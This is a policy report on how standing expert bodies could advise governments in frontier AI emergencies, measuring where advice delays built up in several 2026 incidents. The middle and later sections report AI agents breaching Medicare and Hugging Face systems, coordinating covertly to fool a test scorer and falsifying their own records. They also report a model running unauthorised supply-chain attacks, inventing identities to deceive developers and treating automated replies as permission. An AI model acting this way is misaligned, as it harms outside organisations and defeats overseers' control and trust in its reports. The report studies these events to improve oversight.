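# Standing expert bodies for frontier AI emergencies

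## What an AI emergency demands of expert advisers

A standing expert body is a group of experts whose staff, funding, rules and legal basis are in place before the emergency it advises on. Governments already use such bodies for epidemics and famines. Some researchers now propose one for frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems of the day. It could advise a government within hours or days when such a system causes or threatens large-scale harm. Three kinds of institution are obvious starting points for its design: AI safety institutes, which are government organisations that test advanced models; scientific panels such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses published research; and independent agencies such as central banks. They differ in how quickly they can give advice and in why people would trust it, and making a body faster often makes it less trusted.

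A frontier AI emergency is an event in which one of the most capable AI systems causes or threatens serious harm and a government must decide what to do before the facts are settled. This is much narrower than an "AI incident". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares several competing definitions of that term. The AI Incident Database includes any alleged harm or near-harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a role. The definition used by AIAAIC, another repository, requires a sudden event that "becomes public". A chatbot that gives one customer harmful advice can be an incident under the database's definition without needing a minister's immediate attention. A model that has escaped from a company's servers could be an emergency for days before the public knows, and a definition that requires publicity would exclude it during that time.

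Three examples illustrate the range of AI emergencies. In the first, an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* to ask who would detect the escape, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers could stop it. The example is not far-fetched, since the AI incidents of 2026 included systems acting outside their operators' control. In the second, criminals use a frontier model to find a flaw in hospital software and attack every hospital that runs it, and the health ministry must choose whether to disconnect hospitals that are still working. The third comes from *AI Emergency Preparedness* by Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), who imagine users getting round the safeguards of a publicly released model to develop a biological weapon. Officials might have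 to restrict the model and alert health services without knowing whether anyone has begun laboratory work.

In an AI emergency, advising, deciding and responding are different jobs. Advisers tell the government what is probably happening, how sure they are and what each option would do. Someone with legal authority decides and is accountable for the decision. Responders shut down servers, patch software or treat patients. One organisation can do more than one of these jobs. When the WannaCry ransomware hit British hospitals in 2017, the newly created National Cyber Security Centre both supplied expertise and coordinated the response, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House study (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026). The study recommends that AI safety institutes have formal crisis-response mandates too. Combining the jobs avoids a handover, but it leaves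 advisers judging the results of their own actions, which gives outsiders some reason to discount their assessments of the response.

### The advice delay

Advice delay is the time from the start of an event to the moment when usable advice reaches the person who decides. It is a sum:

advice delay = detection + notification + convening + analysis + delivery

Detection ends when somebody, often inside the AI company, notices that something is wrong. Notification ends when the government knows. Convening is the time it takes to bring the right experts together with permission to see the evidence. Analysis is the time they need to reach a view, and delivery is the time it takes to get that view to the decision-maker in a form she can use. Advice is useful only if these five stages together take less time than she has to decide, counted from the same starting point.

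Because the terms add up, a very quick panel gains little if the company reports late. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). If a government has three days to act, a company that takes the full two days leaves one day for all the other terms, including detection. A company that takes the full five days reports too late for expert advice to help. Companies may well report sooner, but a government cannot plan on that.

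Notification can also fail because employees do not know whom in government to tell. This happens in the loss-of-control scenario that Wasil and colleagues wrote, in which some employees of the AI company see the danger coming. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommend, among other things, that the US government set up a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency and regularly interview staff at AI companies.

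WannaCry shows what happens when advice arrives too late. The ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Some hospital trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because, according to the UK's National Audit Office, they "had not received central advice early enough". By that evening, an independent researcher had stopped the spread by buying a domain name.

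A standing body mostly saves time in convening experts, because its contracts, security clearances and rules are already in place. It can also speed up analysis if its experts have rehearsed with the right tools, and the delivery of advice if they know whom to call. It does much less to speed up detection and notification unless a law or an agreement gives it a direct channel to the companies.

### The argument for building the body beforehand

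The usual argument for building early starts from an intelligence explosion: AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better AI systems, which speed up research further. Its fullest statement is by MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They write about institutions in general; applied to expert advice, the argument runs like this:

1. AI that can substitute for human researchers may compress decades of technical progress into years, so that serious decisions arrive in quick succession.
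2. People and institutions will not speed up to match.
3. New institutions take years to build.
4. So a body that is to help with those decisions must exist before the acceleration begins.

Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster, because companies use more computing power, better algorithms and better methods of drawing ability out of trained models. Once the AI total rivals the human total, they argue, growth in total research effort must jump, probably by enough to fit a century of progress into less than ten years. To show how this would affect decisions, they imagine the twentieth century happening ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to choose his response to the Soviet ultimatum.

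The replay speeds up the crisis along with the technology, but faster research would not by itself make an actual emergency unfold faster. Malware spreads at machine speed whether or not research is accelerating, and a pathogen still needs time to incubate. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect less acceleration where progress depends on slow experiments. Their claim better supports the conclusion that new kinds of emergency would follow one another sooner, experts' knowledge would become outdated faster, and a government would have fewer calm years in which to build anything.

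Rigid schedules can make even an agency with an established advisory procedure slow to convene its experts. Outside advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration met to consider emergency use of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. But the notice period also lets outsiders prepare, attend and object, which helps make the advice credible. An emergency body that drops it will need another way to earn the same confidence.

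MacAskill and Moorhouse give less support for the claim that institutions take years to build than for their other claims. They observe that treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and that even superintelligent AI might not shorten this much. A sceptic could reply that AI systems will be doing the advising by then. They answer that procurement and data-privacy rules may keep officials from using those systems, or officials may not trust them, and that either obstacle would take time to clear. This seems right, but it supports preparing governments to use AI advisers about as much as it supports convening human ones.

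Expert knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly even without an intelligence explosion. A quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold between one annual report and the next, and one that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of about 3.3. People often apply this arithmetic to task length, which is the longest task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Task length measures capability, but danger also depends on who has access to the model, which safeguards hold and whether anyone means harm, so an eightfold rise in task length does not make an emergency eight times as likely or eight times as bad. At either rate, though, experts who rely on last year's report will be describing systems much less capable than the ones in use.

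### How much a government could improvise

The years it takes to build an institution would matter less if governments could put together what they need during an emergency. Mengesha and colleagues examined whether they could in an August 2026 pilot of capability-based planning, a method from defence and homeland security. Planners who use it ask what a government must be able to do across many possible futures, rather than planning only for the most likely one. The team assembled just under thirty scenarios in four classes (loss of control, concentration of power, AI with biology, AI with cyber) and listed 65 capabilities, each an action paired with a target, such as containing a deployed model. For each capability in each scenario, a rater asks whether it is needed, whether a competent government could field it in time without specific preparation, and whether the response fails without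 it. The rater then scores the capability's effectiveness and side effects.

The team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities and judged all but one hard to improvise. Loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 at once, so one missing capability could make the whole response fail. The gap between the capabilities required and those an unprepared government could provide was 62% for loss of control and 36% for cyber, where existing agencies already meet part of the need.

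These ratings are the authors' own judgements. Four of the five did the rating, nobody rated a capability more than twice, and they say they do not hold the results strongly. They had no past loss-of-control emergency to check against, so they could only guess at what a government might manage in one. The pilot is therefore better evidence that the exercise is feasible than that any of its numbers are right.

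Coordination capabilities, such as mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other states, ranked near the top under most of the priority-setting rules the team tried. When the team counted only capabilities that change the course of a crisis while placing only a tolerable burden on others, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed model in 32%. An advisory body belongs among the coordination capabilities, so it would probably be of some use in most emergencies but decisive in few, unless another organisation has the power and the tools to act on its advice.

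Wilkinson and colleagues used documents and interviews to compare the financial crisis of 2007–08, WannaCry and the Covid-19 pandemic. They concluded that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms but rarely create them from scratch. In 2008 it helped that central banks and finance ministries already had staff and legal powers. Even the Financial Stability Board was the successor to an earlier Financial Stability Forum. The World Health Organization also existed before the pandemic, but that was not enough, because it was already weakened and could not enforce anything, and governments acted separately.

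Three cases chosen for their differences cannot establish a rule, and the study mainly examined how crises lead to lasting international governance, not how fast advice arrives. Mengesha and colleagues also cite it for what seems to be the opposite point, that response networks formed during the crises and not before them. The two readings are compatible if we distinguish agencies from contacts. The agencies with budgets and powers already existed when the crisis came, although the British cyber centre was new, while much of the information about WannaCry travelled through informal connections. A government can build contacts cheaply in advance, or late if it must, but money and legal authority are much harder to arrange at short notice.

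### Slower progress, or the wrong emergency

The acceleration may be slower than MacAskill and Moorhouse fear. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be for progress to accelerate without any growth in computing power or human staff. In their model it must satisfy

(return to research effort) × (rise in research effort per unit of capability) × (rise in capability from better algorithms) > 1

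They set the return to research effort at about 1 and the effect of better algorithms at about 6.5, measuring capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score for AI models. To cross the threshold, each extra point must then raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. To estimate the actual increase, they spread the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported from using the company's Claude models over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. That gives about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would make the true average even lower.

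But 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was probably growing, so the latest points may matter more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, though they list shortages of computing power and political resistance among the things that could hold it back. On balance, their estimate weakens the case for haste, because it suggests that governments may have more years to build expert bodies. The need for quick advice during an event stays about the same, since WannaCry did its damage in a day, long before any such acceleration.

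The other worry, which past planning supports, is that a body built early will be built for the wrong emergency. Mengesha and colleagues point out that pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and that the resulting preparations did not allow for transmission without symptoms, a defining feature of Covid-19. In the United States, 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that officials derived from them. The argument for building early also assumes that institutions adapt slowly. If they do, the new body will be slow to correct its founders' mistakes.

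MacAskill and Moorhouse respond to doubts about whether an explosion will come at all by noting that much preparation costs little if it proves unnecessary, while waiting for certainty means starting too late. Their argument addresses the risk of wasting money, but not the risk that a body confidently gives advice suited to a different problem. Mengesha and colleagues address that second risk better by preferring capabilities that are useful in many scenarios and revisiting the list at signposts agreed beforehand. For an expert body, this suggests settling early whatever takes years and serves almost any emergency: the legal basis, the budget, the security vetting, and the lines to ministers and companies. The choice of specialists can stay open for longer if the body vets and contracts a surge roster of outside experts in advance. The drawback is less depth, since virologists who join on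 the second day will still have to learn how the model works, and that time counts toward the analysis term.

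## Where the time went in the AI incidents of 2026

Two AI incidents in 2026 left enough dated records to show where an advice delay builds up. Both involved AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. In June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got into non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurer. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers.

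Both incidents were less serious than the emergencies a standing body would exist to handle. The Medicare portal held no patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Officials might well move faster when lives are at risk. But in both cases a model acted outside its operator's control without the knowledge of the people who would have had to respond.

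Most of the Hugging Face dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The Medicare dates come mainly from emails and text messages that an Australian minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* set these out in order.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days from start |
|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face** | | |
| Agents compromise Hugging Face's systems | 11–13 July | 0 |
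| Hugging Face discloses the attack | 16 July | 5 |
| OpenAI links the attack to its own agents and tells Hugging Face | 20 July | 9 |
| OpenAI says so publicly | 21 July | 10 |
| Outside investigators agree terms with OpenAI | 29 July | 18 |
| OpenAI and the investigators publish their reports | 26 August | 46 |
| **Medicare portal (Australian time)** | | |
| Agent gains access | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | by 12 August | 54 |
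| OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of it | 19 September | 92 |
| The government tells the public | 24 September | 97 |

Notification came 83 days after the agent gained access to Medicare, counting in either country's local time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) dates the access to 18 June, which would make the wait 84 days, but that count mixes two time zones. It was already 19 June in Canberra when the agent got in.

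Two cases cannot show what is typical, and OpenAI supplied the dates for everything that happened inside OpenAI. The choice of start date also partly determines the figures. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had reached the open internet on 8 July, and counting from then adds three days to every figure. Officials may also hear of findings privately long before they are published. The UK's AI Security Institute made 122 test runs on 25–28 July and its findings became public on 4–5 August, but it could have briefed ministers at any point in between. More dates may still come out. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming chairs of US congressional committees have promised to investigate AI companies.

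### The alerts before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's monitoring tools detected signs of trouble well before the attack. After an alert on 27 June, responders found that agents working on the same benchmark had improvised a message board to communicate with one another. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July a second alert followed the failure of an internal system, and responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the system offline and repaired it. Cybersecurity testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the open internet the next day.

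OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time what the messages between agents meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. The detection term therefore includes two delays, one before a tool raises an alert and another before somebody understands it, and in this case the second was longer.

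Hugging Face, the victim, understood its own part of the incident first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected the intrusion that week, that an autonomous system of AI agents carried it out, and that the company had informed law enforcement. Hugging Face used AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first did not help because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. It then switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and used it on its own machines. Expert advisers would lose time to the same obstacle unless they had chosen and tested a suitable model beforehand.

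Hugging Face did not know whose agents were involved. OpenAI contacted it on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's own data was safe. Three days later, after a new alert at OpenAI, the two companies compared their findings and realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI invited the outside investigators, who were two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000.

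OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked the investigators to add. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation and its planned remedies. By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions and 1.2 million entries from the message board, and they had spoken with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not query the model behind most of the attack or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove anything not already public from the report, but the investigators could tell readers whether it had removed anything important, without having to agree on the wording with OpenAI.

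Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) had described models trying to steal the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, because many had impossible tasks and were looking for a general way to fool it. In a sample of 100 agents, about 60% had this main motive, and about 30% were mainly after solutions or other agents' records. These percentages are rough, because an AI model classified the agents and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully. The motive would still matter to an official deciding whether other tests should continue, since moving the answers would not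 stop agents from cooperating to deceive the scorer.

It is unclear how much of this OpenAI had already worked out. OpenAI described the message board at a security conference on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and its final report drew on the outside investigation. The investigators say the company's understanding developed alongside theirs.

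The 46 days from the attack to their report divide up like this:

9 days (OpenAI finds the link) + 9 days (agreeing terms) + 28 days (analysis, review and publication) = 46 days

The investigators submitted a first draft on 1 August, three days after the agreement. It said they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete their records were. Their transcripts at that point later turned out to cover roughly 30% of the relevant activity. They asked for a fuller set on 3 August. OpenAI replied that assembling it would take substantial additional time, and the investigators received most of what they needed on 15 August. During that last visit, they learned that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them small as far as the investigators could tell. Anyone giving advice based on the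 first draft would have taken those records at face value.

The three investigators could not have read the material themselves in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. This is probably the clearest example in the incident of speed reducing trust, since readers of the report have to rely partly on a model from the company under investigation.

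On the forum LessWrong, a reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the terms of access "extremely restrictive" and blamed OpenAI, not the investigators. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, with legislation to compel it if companies refuse. The existing terms were quicker to arrange, though, because OpenAI could agree to them within days and no legislature had to act.

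### The Medicare portal

Australia's AI Safety Institute, which the government had launched early in 2026, heard about the Medicare incident 92 days after it happened:

54 days (detection) + 29 days (notification) + 9 days (reaching the institute) = 92 days

Detection took the longest. OpenAI found the Australian breach while searching old test and training runs for misbehaviour, a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. The Australian government had noticed nothing, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said its investigation would ask why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.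 By then, OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day on its review and using about 7,000 dedicated processors to search some 50 petabytes of data.

OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but waited another four weeks to report it. It told the government that it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then reported the incident through a mailbox meant for security tips from the public. Kwon apologised at the hearing and said the company had learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information. He said it would now notify affected parties immediately and would support mandatory reporting, which the government was considering. Information Age reported in late November that the incident had put the government in a stronger position to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation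 in 2027.

The last nine days passed inside the government. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not see the email for almost 36 hours. After a weekend, its staff confirmed the flaw on Tuesday 15 September, told the country's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline. Until then, anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it. On the Saturday, an aide to the responsible minister texted Services Australia's security chief to ask whether he had involved the AI Safety Institute. He had not, because his team had concentrated on verifying and containing the problem. The aide suggested telling the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The institute's general manager contacted the security chief soon afterwards.

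OpenAI and Services Australia both wanted to be sure of the facts before telling anyone else. Waiting avoids false alarms and is sensible for a routine software flaw, but in a frontier AI emergency it would keep the experts out while the facts are unsettled, which is when the government most needs them.

Other companies' tests suggest that long gaps are not unique to OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The public therefore learned of the earliest access about three months or more after it happened, though Anthropic may have told the organisations sooner. Google's Gemini model also got into three companies' systems during a test in May, according to a Ukrainian news report (bzh.life, *ШІ-агент OpenAI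 зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*), but the delay cannot be calculated without a firm date for when those companies learned of it.

### What a standing body could have shortened

In the Medicare case, a standing body would have saved little time by itself. If OpenAI's email had gone straight to one, the experts would have had it after 83 days instead of 92. A strict reporting deadline might have removed most of the 29 days before the email. Shortening the first 54 days would have depended on OpenAI searching its own records or the government watching its own portal more closely.

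A standing body could have done more after the Hugging Face attack. Standing terms of access would have removed most of the nine days before the investigators had an agreement. Settling in advance which records a company must preserve and hand over might have removed much of the 12-day wait for the fuller transcripts. Cleared officials could also have read an unredacted draft before publication, which came five days after the investigators returned their final text. The analysis would still have been slow. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR expects a full investigation, including of the causes in a model's training, to take weeks or months, though it thinks narrower first inquiries could establish basic facts sooner.

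Outside experts might also have helped before the attack if OpenAI had told them about the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, since they would have had no testing schedule to protect. But OpenAI's responders knew the main facts and still misjudged their importance, and outsiders might have done the same. A body that received every such alert from every company would also spend most of its time on false alarms.

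The four days between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's discovery look easier to shorten. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that the attackers' software seemed to be built on a tool for security research. A specialist who read that had good reason to ask the few companies running large cybersecurity tests whether the agents were theirs. OpenAI might at first have said no, since it did not yet suspect its own models, but the question would have given it a reason to check its logs three days before the next alert.

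## Using an AI safety institute as the emergency adviser

A specialist who read Hugging Face's disclosure and thought of calling the AI companies would most likely have worked at an AI safety institute. An institute has several things that a committee of professors lacks. It pays its technical staff, so they are at work when an emergency begins. It has computing power and secure premises for running dangerous tests. Companies have already let it examine some of their models, and analysis can start sooner if its staff have tested the model involved. Its managers work inside government and know which officials to call.

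### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain founded the first such institute in November 2023, after ChatGPT took ministers by surprise. Its mission, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its three core functions were testing advanced models, doing safety research, and passing information between companies, researchers and governments. Emergency advice was not among them, though ministers hoped the tests would give early warning. The institute was not a regulator, took no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and relied on companies to share information voluntarily.

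The institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025, according to a note on one of its older posts (AISI, 2024). By mid-2026, it had more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. It is still a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, so an urgent finding can reach the prime minister very directly.

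AISI's role in the UK's crisis response is less clear. In a cyberattack, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) would probably advise the victims while AISI explained what the model could do. If a model escaped, no agency would be as obvious a choice to lead the response. Chatham House researchers were still recommending formal crisis-response mandates for AI safety institutes in 2026, which suggests that AISI did not have one.

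### From a test result to a ministers' letter

AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview shows how quickly an institute's work can reach ministers. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected companies, for defensive security work. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* does not give the date its access began. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* dates AISI's access to the April launch, though it calls the model by a later version's name.

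The testers started with short challenges in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The testers then had it attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

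With only ten attempts, a model with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% could plausibly have succeeded three times. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and setting off alerts carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

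On 15 April, eight days after the announcement, the technology secretary and the security minister wrote an open letter to business leaders. *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) reported AISI's finding that Mythos was substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before, and its estimate that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight. The letter asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, obtain a basic government security certificate and sign up for the NCSC's warnings. The NCSC's chief executive also published a letter in the Financial Times, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that by 11 May the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority were planning briefings for banks, insurers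 and exchanges.

Eight days is fast for government, and access to the model made that possible. Ireland's NCSC had no way to test the model, so for its *National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) statement on Anthropic's Mythos Preview model* it could only review the technical material that Anthropic had published.

But the advice was also easy to give, because nobody was under attack and the ministers recommended precautions they would have recommended anyway. They left out AISI's caveat about undefended networks, which did little harm, since updating software is sensible whether or not Mythos can beat a good security team. A health minister deciding whether to disconnect working hospitals would badly need that caveat. The episode shows that an institute can get a finding to ministers within days, but it is much weaker evidence that ministers would get advice precise enough for a hard choice.

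The finding was also soon out of date. A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The increase from 3 to 6 could be due to chance, but the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, an industrial systems simulation that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

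### Testing what a model does unasked

The April tests measured what a model could do on instruction. In September, AISI published an evaluation of what OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did without permission, which is closer to the question an adviser would face after a loss of control. The testers gave the model a security task in a simulation, with OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks switched off, and checked whether it attacked software outside the task. In 29.2% of runs, it completed a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people will download). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

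Some of Astra's behaviour would matter to anyone trying to contain such a model. It invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Complete attacks still occasionally occurred when AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope.

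AISI's main reservation is that the model may have noticed signs that it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. The institute tested Astra before its public release in early September but didn't publish the results until 28 September. OpenAI and ministers could have heard them sooner, but everyone else had to wait until more than three weeks after the release.

AISI published a further test on 1 December. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a better-protected simulated network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The older GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*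 (2026) reported that a typical successful run cost $168 in computing for the newer model and $429 for the older one.

The caveats are again large. The models had no safeguards, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the network's router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Still, GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for almost three months by then, though with safeguards. Even an institute with early access can be late to learn what a model can do, because it must first build a test hard enough to show it.

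The NCSC published advice alongside the result. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, told organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days and to take offline any old systems they could not monitor or repair. This time the advice came with a caveat. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that Haigh also warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

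### The American centre and the Super Intelligence Force

The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In 2024 it tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI jointly with the British institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a move away from "safety". The centre kept its testing role after this change. In May 2026, MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* still described it as the federal entity responsible for evaluating frontier models. In autumn 2026, after the president had told officials to call AI "super intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

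The centre also works through voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the centre's experts found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The experts at first thought attackers could not use the flaws, but then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent and could take over the session about half the time. An executive order of June 2026 provides for the government to preview the most capable models before any other outside partner, but this is also voluntary, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

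On 16 October, the centre and two security agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which gives guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. It covers cases in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's controls. That definition would probably fit both the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach. The ten practices include preserving evidence and notifying the government, but they are voluntary. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST was still planning a community of incident managers and an update to its main response guidance.

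The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is a group of officials who coordinate federal policy, though its name suggests an emergency unit. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). His three vice chairs run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering office, and the government's personnel office, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The vice president and the defence secretary are members.

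The Force has 120 days to report on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the possible costs of regulation. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement, or about ten days later if counted from the first meeting, in mid-October. At that meeting, the members adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The Force therefore sought technical advice from another body, which usually writes studies.

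Since then, incident reporting has become one of the Force's main concerns. It told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026) and is considering whether to recommend making this compulsory. On 17 October, Clayton said that after Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests, officials "immediately" told the company to help those affected (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, 2026). In a memorandum of 13 October, the attorney general set up a Justice Department task force whose jobs include serving as the department's main contact with Clayton's group (ExecutiveGov, *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*).

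A group this senior could shorten the last term of the advice delay, since the people who receive the advice already belong to it. It still needs someone to do the analysis, and the renamed centre is the natural candidate, but it is unclear how the centre's findings would reach the Force during an emergency. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has objected that the initiative lacks a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

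### The international network

The institutes also belong to a network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI reported in July that the network had met in Seoul in 2026 to work on best practice in evaluation. A year earlier, members had run a joint exercise that tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Work like this would help in an emergency, because institutes that measure danger in the same way can compare results without first having to agree on methods, and staff who have run an exercise together know whom to contact.

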